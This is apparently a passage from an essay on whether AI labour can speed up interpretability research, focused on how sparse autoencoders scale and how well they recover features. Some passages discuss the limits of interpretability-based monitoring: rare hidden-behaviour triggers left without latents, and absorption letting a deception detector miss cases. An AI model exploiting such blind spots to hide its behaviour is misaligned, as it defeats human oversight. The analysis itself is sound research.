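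Carlsmith replied that if an AI system proposed such an explanation, people could probably test it. The reader answered by pointing to the explanations that no AI system proposes. A person can usually check a system's report that a paper has missed something, but can't confirm a report that it has missed nothing. The reader had already seen chatbots pass over serious confusions in this way. Carlsmith thought other fields would face much the same difficulty. For example, nobody can confirm that there is no better design than the transformer, but a company can still test each new design that an AI system suggests. He also expected companies to work hard on the problem, because it affects so much profitable research.

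This asymmetry is a minor problem for people who want better tools, since they only have to recognise a good idea when they see one. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because they need an assurance that, according to the reader, nobody can check.

### Work that more researchers cannot shorten

Some work takes a long time however many people join in. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point about alignment in his 2022 post *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can do 900 of these at the same time, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people to a chain doesn't shorten it. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the chains and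 36 on the separate pieces. Adding more people wouldn't make the work finish any sooner.

Soares thought that studying an actual AI system with transparency tools was the clearest example of work that many people could share, although he doubted that it would succeed in practice. He thought that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds had to happen in sequence. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often grows up around slightly wrong ideas. The next generation learns enough from those ideas to see the problem and is young enough to replace them with better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argued, a field with five years left will fail no matter how big it gets.

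A commenter thought that interpretability might involve both serial and parallel work. Working out how to interpret transformers at all could take a series of steps that each depend on the last, even if many people could then apply the method in parallel. Gao's plan is also partly serial. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, then use what he learns to do the same for GPT-2.

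The argument is weaker when the new workers are AI systems, because they may think faster as well as being more numerous. A system that thinks ten times as fast as people would finish 25 years of their reasoning in two and a half years. A new generation of AI systems also doesn't take decades to produce, although one trained on the old generation's papers might repeat the bad ideas in them.

Extra workers also help when nobody knows which chain to follow. Suppose every research direction eventually succeeds, but takes 10, 20 or 30 years with equal probability. One researcher succeeds after 20 years on average. If ten researchers follow ten unrelated directions, the first success comes after about 10.2 years on average. Adding thousands more researchers can't bring that below 10 years. The benefit shrinks if the directions are related, which is a particular worry with a thousand copies of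 the same AI system.

### How much a bottleneck costs

The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of research time that AI cannot speed up, and suppose that AI makes the rest s times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes c + (1 − c)/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If c is 0.2 and s is 100, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 years, a speed-up of about 4.8. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise the speed-up above 5. The table gives other cases. All the inputs are illustrative, not measurements of interpretability research.

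| Share that AI cannot speed up (c) | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If c is 20%, a company that has already made the rest of the work 100 times faster gains almost nothing by making it 1,000 times faster, because the overall speed-up rises only from 4.8 to 5.0. Halving c to 10% instead would raise the overall speed-up to 9.2. At that point, the money is better spent on reducing the bottleneck than on more AI researchers.

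Human checking is probably part of c, and companies have some control over it. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could continue their research while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. A mistake could then spread into a lot of later work before anyone notices it. Long experiments and chains of ideas that depend on one another are also part of c and are harder to remove.

These figures give sceptics only limited support. A speed-up of 4.8 would cut ten years of research to about two, which is an enormous change for a field this young. But the formula assumes that the work leads to the goal. If a research programme rests on the wrong concept, AI will bring it to a dead end 4.8 times sooner, which is still useful if somebody recognises the dead end.

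### Could AGI have the ideas itself?

The main reply to the whole argument is that having ideas is part of a researcher's job. AGI could by definition do that job, so it could look for new concepts as well as run experiments. People came up with superposition, so AGI could have come up with it too. Some obstacles would remain, such as the difficulty of computing certain explanations, which mathematical results have shown to be very high, but a lack of concepts wouldn't obviously be one of them.

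The reply depends on how good the AI is. Most skilled researchers never have an idea as influential as superposition, and AI systems at their level might run excellent experiments for a long time without having one either. Carlsmith means systems at or above the level of the top human experts. A million weaker systems might produce such an idea through the sheer number of attempts, but someone would then have to pick it out from a great many bad ones.

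A sceptic who accepts that AGI can have ideas needs another reason to expect a delay. People might be unable to tell which ideas are good, the ideas might have to come one after another, or people might not be able to absorb them fast enough. The first reason looks fairly weak for claims about what a network contains. Once somebody had thought of testing saliency maps by scrambling the layers, anyone could repeat the test, and an AI system could run thousands like it. The first reason is much stronger for the claim that an explanation is complete. AI systems that think quickly could shorten the wait for ideas that have to come in order, except where each idea has to be tested in an experiment that takes months.

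The need for people to learn the new concepts may be the hardest of these obstacles to get round. Suppose AI systems develop ten new concepts, each building on the last, and the final one makes sense of a model's behaviour. To follow the explanation, a person would have to learn all ten. Some uses don't require that. If a tool built on the tenth concept keeps finding flaws that testers have planted in models, a company can use it without understanding why it works, just as it can use a probe. But a company that wants to rule out hidden behaviour has to either follow the explanation or trust the AI systems that produced it, and it wanted the explanation because nobody knew whether to trust AI systems.

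## What more compute buys in sparse autoencoders

Companies have already tried fixed-method scaling on SAEs, so both arguments can be tested against measurements. Since 2023, the models researchers apply SAEs to have grown from a one-layer toy transformer to models with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights). The extra compute has produced bigger dictionaries and more accurate reconstructions. But accuracy improves slowly as compute increases, and it may level off well short of perfect.

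### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE handles one activation vector, x, at a time. Its encoder multiplies x by a table of weights to give every latent in the dictionary a score. In a design called TopK, the SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each surviving latent's direction by the latent's score and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction, x′. In symbols:

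z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x′ = W_dec z + b

error = |x − x′|²

Here z is the list of scores after the cut, W_enc and W_dec are the encoder's and decoder's weights, and b is an offset. The error is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′. Training adjusts the weights and the offset to minimize this error over a huge number of activation vectors.

As a small example, suppose the vectors have three numbers and the dictionary has four latents, with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). The offset is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. If x is (4, 1, 3), the four scores are 4, 1, 3 and −4. With k set to 2, the SAE keeps the 4 and the 3, so the reconstruction is (4, 0, 3) and the error is 1. An all-zero reconstruction would have an error of 16 + 1 + 9 = 26, so 1/26, or about 4%, of the vector is unexplained. With k set to 1, the reconstruction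 is (4, 0, 0) and the error is 10, so about 38% is unexplained.

Researchers do the same calculation over a large sample. They divide the SAE's total error by the error they would get from guessing the average activation every time. The result is the fraction of unexplained variance, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than guessing the average.

Many earlier SAEs have no fixed k. Their training instead adds a penalty to the error, equal to the sum of the scores times some number λ, which discourages the SAE from using many latents. The penalty also teaches the SAE to set its scores too low. For example, if the correct score for a latent is 4 and λ is 1, the total of error and penalty is (4 − score)² + score, which is lowest at a score of 3.5. TopK avoids this problem because it has no penalty.

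### Two large studies from 2024

In 2024 two companies tested whether SAEs would work on large commercial models. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the penalty design to train three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

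A large dictionary is only useful if the SAE uses it. Both teams called a latent dead if it had not been active in ten million tokens, and Anthropic's larger SAEs had a lot of dead latents:

| SAE | Latents | Dead | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
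| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Anthropic's largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as its smallest, but only about 11 times as many were in use. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Sonnet seems to be the total number of latents in the largest SAE. If so, the number in use was closer to 12 million, or about 1% of the billion concepts he thought a model might contain.

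OpenAI's SAE was half the size and had more latents in use. Without any countermeasures, Gao and colleagues had seen up to 90% of latents die. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they trained dead latents to predict whatever the rest of the SAE had failed to rebuild. This extra training task added only about 10% to the training compute. TopK also rebuilt activations more accurately than the penalty design with the same number of active latents, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. The comparison is rough because the two companies worked on different models, but a few modest ideas seem to have helped more here than doubling the size of the dictionary.

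### How fast the error falls

Both teams found that error falls with compute roughly as a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same proportion. Anthropic published no absolute figures for compute. Gao and colleagues expressed theirs as a fraction, C, of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Their formula is

unexplained variance = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084).

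This comes to 0.31 for an SAE that uses a ten-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and 0.24 for one that uses a hundred times as much. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the second term by about 18%, so halving that term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. More compute doesn't change the 0.09.

Those returns are poor, but the starting point was very cheap. A company could increase its spending on SAEs a thousandfold and still spend far less than it spent on the model. If the formula still held, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would leave about 0.15 unexplained, but nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that scale.

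Gao and colleagues were uneasy about this way of measuring progress because a bigger dictionary makes low error easier to reach, whether or not the latents are any good. An SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it. The team therefore also trained SAEs of different sizes until each stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about ten times as much compute to process, so training takes about 45 times as much compute in total. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to that point.

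Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error with k held constant, and the SAEs' error fell more slowly as the team added latents. A company that moves to a bigger model therefore has to spend more on its SAEs to keep the same error.

### How rare a concept can be

SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur, as Templeton and colleagues found for groups of related concepts such as chemical elements and cities. Extra latents therefore mostly go to rarer concepts. If a latent doesn't activate for ten million tokens, OpenAI's training method treats it as dead and tries to repurpose it. Gao and colleagues therefore regarded one token in ten million as a rough minimum frequency, although they thought some rarer latents might survive.

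In 40 billion training tokens, a concept that appears once in ten million tokens appears about 4,000 times. One that appears once in a billion, as the trigger for a hidden behaviour could, appears only 40 times, and an SAE trained this way would probably have no latent for it. More training data would provide more examples, but researchers would also have to relax the rule about dead latents.

### What the error does to the model

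For a more meaningful measure than unexplained variance, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. So even with 16 million latents and only one layer replaced, the reconstruction errors cancelled roughly the improvement that the other 90% of the compute had produced.

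A more common measure makes the same SAE look almost perfect, with a score of 98.2%. Researchers set the layer's activations to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The score is the share of this damage avoided by using the SAE's reconstructions instead of zeros. But zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor SAE avoids most of it. For example, if zeroing the layer adds 10 to the model's prediction error, an SAE that scores 98.2% still adds 0.18, and a difference of that size can separate a good language model from a much weaker one.

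### Training SAEs on the largest models

OpenAI's largest SAE was too big for one processor, so the team split it into 512 parts, which had to communicate on every step to work out which k latents had the highest scores overall. The team also wrote code to skip multiplications by zero, since nearly all the scores are zero once only the top k are kept. In theory, this cuts the compute needed for training by up to a factor of six. The remaining compute goes mainly to the encoder, which still has to score every latent. At the largest sizes, a simple version of the program could be ten times slower. This fits Olah's description of superposition as mostly an engineering problem, at least for training the dictionary.

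Since then, groups have trained SAEs on much larger open models. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning data and the other on mathematics. Goodfire later moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

With a model that big, just collecting the activations is a large job. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company saved one layer's activations for three billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. To run large models efficiently, software mixes pieces of many texts together and breaks long texts into chunks. Goodfire modified one such program to copy out each activation without delaying the model and to record which token it came from. Each machine had eight graphics processors and handled 14,000 tokens a second, so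 ten machines could finish the job in six hours. A simpler method would have taken the same machines close to a week.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on these activations and used its latents to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. This is good evidence that the engineering works on a trillion-parameter model, but it reveals little about how much of the model the SAE captured, because Goodfire published neither the SAE's dictionary size nor its error. Goodfire also trained its SAE on less than a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI used.

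Small SAEs now take very little compute to train. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) describes training one for a nine-billion-parameter model in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, including the time to collect the activations. At the reported collection speed, four hours would cover at most about 78 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would come up about eight times at most.

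### The part that stays unexplained

If the constant in OpenAI's formula is real, part of every activation will stay out of reach however large the SAE gets. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked closely at this remainder. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. For layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter model, with about 60 latents active on each token, the fitted curve is

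unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of latents in the dictionary. It gives the following values:

| Latents (W) | Term that shrinks | Unexplained variance | Share due to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.26 | 73% |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.22 | 85% |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.20 | 92% |

The error is the sum of a constant, 0.186, and a term that roughly halves each time the dictionary grows tenfold. On this curve, going from 100,000 latents to 10 million removes about a fifth of the error, and an infinite dictionary would remove only about 8% of what remained.

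Engels and colleagues then asked how much of the SAE's error could be predicted from the original activation, x. They fitted a matrix on 150,000 activations to predict the error from x as accurately as possible, then tested it on another 97,000. The part of the error that the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

The tiny SAE from earlier shows why the split might matter. If its dictionary had no latent for (0, 1, 0), every reconstruction would lack the second number in x. A matrix could predict this error exactly by copying that number, and adding the missing latent would fix it. Now suppose the dictionary has that latent and k is 2. For (4, 1, 3), the SAE drops the 1. For (4, 1, 0.5), it keeps the 1 and drops the 0.5. Which number it drops depends on how the numbers compare, so no single matrix can predict the error for all inputs. It also isn't obvious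 that an extra latent would help.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The linear error shrank as the dictionaries got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. The constant in the fitted curve is slightly higher than this nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would also remain in a very wide SAE.

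Several tests suggested that the two kinds of error differ. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind separately. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of it unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. Another test relied on the fact that if a vector is a sum of a few nearly unrelated features, a simple linear formula should predict its length quite well. Across 329 SAEs, the formula worked noticeably less well for nonlinear error than for linear error. So nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still pick up.

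Nonlinear error also harms the model's predictions, though. When the team added either kind of error back into the reconstructions, predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much of the activation they had restored, so the network seems to use both.

The nonlinear part of the error may come from the SAE rather than from anything strange in the network. An SAE can find the right latents and still get their scores slightly wrong. To test this, Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from known latents and added measured amounts of noise to either the activations or the SAE's output. Noise added to the output, which simulated the SAE's mistakes, showed up mostly as nonlinear error. But the method stopped working when they built the artificial data from random directions, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

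If it is right, a better design might remove some of the error that a larger dictionary cannot. The team tried two improvements. In one, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best scores, which reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. In the other, they predicted the error from the output of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, which accounted for 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

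### Why the floor might not be a floor

A constant in a fitted curve is a guess about how dictionaries that nobody has trained would perform. Gao and colleagues had expected no constant, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything perfectly. They added one because it made the curve fit their data much better, and they said they didn't fully understand why.

One of their experiments shows how the error could seem to have a floor when it doesn't. They trained SAEs on random noise and found that the error was proportional to the number of latents to the power −0.04. For activations from GPT-2, a small older model, the power was about −0.26. A tenfold increase in latents therefore removes about 45% of the error on GPT-2's activations but only 9% on noise. If activations contain some noise, or anything else with as little structure, the error from it will look constant over the sizes tested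 so far, although it is falling very slowly.

The estimates also disagree with each other. Gao and colleagues fitted another formula to SAEs trained until they stopped improving, and its floor depends on k. For GPT-4, the floor is about 0.20 when k is 32 and 0.16 when k is 512. The formula based on compute has a floor of 0.09 for the same model, so at least one of these estimates is probably wrong. If the floor depends on k, researchers can lower it by letting more latents be active at once, but then a person has more latents to read for every token.

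Engels and colleagues' evidence that nonlinear error stays flat as dictionaries grow comes from middle layers. In the other Gemma layers they checked, the error fell somewhat, though they had too few SAEs there to be sure.

The choice of text also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs made for one subject with Gemma Scope's general ones, on the same Gemma models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity. One subject is easier to cover than all text, so this doesn't lower the floor for text in general. But specialising could be a sensible trade for someone who only needs to understand how a model handles one subject.

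A bigger SAE of the same kind is a very expensive way for a company to try to remove the last part of the error, whether that part is fixed or falls by 9% with each tenfold increase in latents. The evidence supports the sceptics here, as long as their claim is only about scaling a fixed method. It doesn't show that the missing idea has to be a deep one. The idea might be a better encoder, just as a change to the training procedure fixed dead latents. Engels and colleagues also found that small and large SAEs do badly on the same tokens, so researchers or AI agents could test a new design cheaply at a small size before paying for a large one.

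### Curved features that absorb latents

Even while the error is falling, the extra latents may not represent new concepts. SAEs describe activations using straight directions, but some features seem to be curved. A feature for the month of the year, for example, might form a circle, with December next to January. The short Goodfire paper *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out how such features could affect an SAE as it grows. It uses "feature manifold" to mean a feature that takes up several dimensions.

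They first trained SAEs only on points on a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild any point, but most points need two of them at once. With 24 latents, each can cover a short stretch of the circle, and fewer have to be active together. These SAEs used the penalty design, which rewards having fewer latents active together, so their scores kept improving slightly as they covered the circle more finely. For a person trying to understand the model, 24 latents for one circle may be no better than four.

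Suppose an SAE has one latent to spare. It could go to a curved feature that is present on 10% of tokens and already has many latents, or to a new feature that is present on one token in a million. Suppose also that a feature with no latents adds a loss of 1 on each token where it is present. If another latent reduces the curved feature's loss on such tokens by 0.0001, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per token. A latent for the new feature can save at most 0.000001 per token, a tenth as much. Training will therefore favour the curved feature and leave the rare one without a latent.

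The general model works the same way. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features have directions at right angles to one another, though they admit that neither assumption is strictly true. They rank the features from most to least common, with the feature at rank i appearing at a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Features therefore become rare more quickly down the ranking when α is large. The loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β), so if β is small, a feature can keep absorbing many latents, each of which reduces the loss only slightly.

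When every feature is a simple on-or-off direction, an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features. If α is 0.5, an SAE ten times larger reaches features about 32 times rarer, which is what a company would hope to get for its money. Curved features leave this picture more or less intact if β is larger than α, because the number of features found still grows in step with N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only in proportion to

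N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. A single curved feature may be enough to take up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, that feature absorbed 97 million of an SAE's 100 million latents, and the SAE found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes of real features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss on high-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But real features usually vary in strength as well, which puts the points at different distances from the centre. When the team added this variation, extra latents stopped helping after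 about two per dimension, or about four for a circle. The team considers this case more realistic and calls it probably the strongest argument against the worry.

The evidence from real SAEs is also fairly reassuring. If thousands of latents were crowded onto one curved feature, many would point in almost the same direction, but few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs that the team examined. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents that were almost identical to a neighbour, and in the one SAE where the team looked further, all of those neighbours were dead. A larger share of latents had close neighbours in an older image classifier, but these could have been duplicates.

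The values of α and β for a real model are still unknown. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how steeply the activity of Gemma Scope latents falls from the most common to the rarest. But the slopes they measured were only −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so α would be negative, which would rule out the bad case. This evidence is not conclusive, because the slopes cover only the middle of the ranking and latents may not match real features one to one. The error curve cannot show which case applies either, because their model predicts a smooth power law in both. A company could therefore see its error fall as forecast while most of its new latents went to features that the SAE had already found.

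## Whether sparse autoencoders find the right parts

A more accurate SAE brings researchers closer to understanding a network only if its latents match the features the network uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a real network, so the most direct test is to construct activations from chosen features and check whether an SAE recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, so in principle they could have matched the features exactly.

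When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. It had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can explain this much variance with the wrong latents because, with 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, it can usually choose 20 that combine to get fairly close to an activation.

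In a second test, the most common feature was active about one time in 16 and the rarest about one time in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If each design had recovered exactly the most common features, TopK's would account for about 99% of all the times any feature was active, and the others' for only 50 to 59%. Even TopK missed more than half of the features, mostly rare ones, and the trigger for a hidden behaviour might be among those.

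In real networks, a better reconstruction score can even go with worse predictions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log, compares SAEs for two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. With eight latents active on each token, the SAE left 19% of the variance unexplained in the smaller model and 4% in the larger. But replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 66% and the larger one's by 76%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, so the SAE's total error was nearly four times as big, even though it was a smaller share of that variance.

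More compute helped a lot here. Each SAE had trained on only ten million tokens, and the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlapped. When the experimenter used 32 active latents and ten times as much training data, the loss rose by only 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller one, so undertraining caused at least part of the original problem.

### When features collide

Cui, Zhang and colleagues worked out mathematically when an SAE can recover the true features (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ICLR 2026). They assumed that superposition holds and that each feature is absent with probability S, then derived an exact formula for the best standard SAE. This SAE recovers the true features as S approaches 1, when each feature is almost never active. Otherwise it generally fails, because some features shrink in its output and others vanish.

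In the earlier example of five features around a circle, this happens when A and C are active together. Their readings each shrink from 1 to 0.19, and the offset then removes both, leaving only a reading for B, which is inactive. Such collisions hardly ever happen if the features are active rarely enough.

Cui and colleagues' remedy changes the error that the SAE tries to minimise. The standard error treats every number in the activation vector equally. Theirs gives each number a weight:

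weighted error = w₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + w₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + …

The weight is close to 1 for a number that mostly reflects one feature and smaller for a number that mixes several. For example, missing a number by 2 adds 4 to the error if its weight is 1, but only 1 if its weight is 0.25. Training therefore puts less emphasis on fitting the mixed numbers, which cause the most interference. Cui and colleagues report that this weighting improved recovery of the true features, and they tested the theory on real language and vision models.

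This modified method doesn't need a bigger dictionary, but researchers have to know which numbers are mixed. In a real network they don't, so the team used stand-ins, such as how consistent the meaning is across the inputs that activate each number. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee success either. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, each feature was absent more than 99% of the time, and three of the four designs still failed.

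### No dictionary size is final

If SAEs were converging on the network's own features, a large enough SAE would contain all of them, and a larger one would add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice.

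Spending more on a larger dictionary did produce some new features. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size.

Many of the other latents divided old information differently. Sometimes one latent splits into several. In an earlier Anthropic study, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, one of them for letters and another for digits. Latents can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active for a blue square. Training rewards this because fewer latents are active, even if the network has no feature for blue squares.

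To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latents of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 latents as a combination of about four parts, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, an AI model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

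The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, though. The rest might include something specific to Einstein, since a model needs to tell him apart from other famous German scientists. So the experiment shows that many latents have readable parts, but not that the network uses them.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". The general latent may not fire on "lion", even though its label suggests that it would. If the general latent were for deception, a monitor that relied on it could miss the kinds of deception that had their own latents.

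More compute doesn't fix absorption. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier results in which absorption got worse with larger dictionaries and with longer training. Leask and colleagues respond to splitting and merging by dropping the assumption that one correct dictionary exists. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, while other researchers look for another way to find the network's basic units. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but nothing in their results suggests that the list of features was nearly complete.

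### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

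SAEs trained on a small model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only one SAE would probably miss interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

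Longer training and larger dictionaries both take more compute, but longer training increased the overlap between seeds while larger dictionaries reduced it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Ten times as much training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, and by then it had nearly stopped falling.

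The unstable latents didn't seem to matter much on average. The team found that removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents often responded to superficial things such as word fragments or punctuation. But they were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a rarely active latent can have a small average effect and still matter a great deal when it is active.

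Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs had different directions but together filled much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can correctly describe the same position on a map, one using distances north and east and the other using distances along the directions of two local roads. To see whether this could explain the results, the team made artificial activations from 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with almost every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

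One response to unstable latents is to use SAEs with the older penalty design, which have almost none. But in the team's comparison, one such SAE explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents explained 89%. The team also tried pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After a short period of further training, this dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. The extra runs take more compute, but using the same compute for one longer run would not have solved the problem. A third response is to interpret the shared region instead of individual latents.

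### Readable latents from random networks

Researchers often judge latents by whether people can understand them. To do this at scale, they ask an AI model to label a latent using examples of text that activate it. A second AI model then uses the label to predict which other text will activate the latent, and its accuracy is the latent's score. If the score measures what a network has learned, it should be low for latents from an untrained network.

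Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by replacing the weights of several language models with random numbers and training SAEs on the randomized models. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the randomized version scored about as well as those from the trained version. The gap between trained and randomized versions was clearer in the smallest models. Training SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results in the cases the team checked.

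The labels from a random network can still be accurate, because the network passes on information about which word it received. A latent might really be active on "percent" and nothing else. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, which confirmed that this information mattered. A researcher could therefore read hundreds of accurate labels without finding out anything about what the model learned in training.

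Two other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds, and the share of stable latents fell sharply when they used a random version of GPT-2. These are better tests of an SAE, though passing them doesn't prove that its latents are the right ones.

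Korznikov and colleagues ran a different check, using a fully trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 73,728 latents that were partly random. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. The table gives results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents. The probing score measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score reflects whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

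| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

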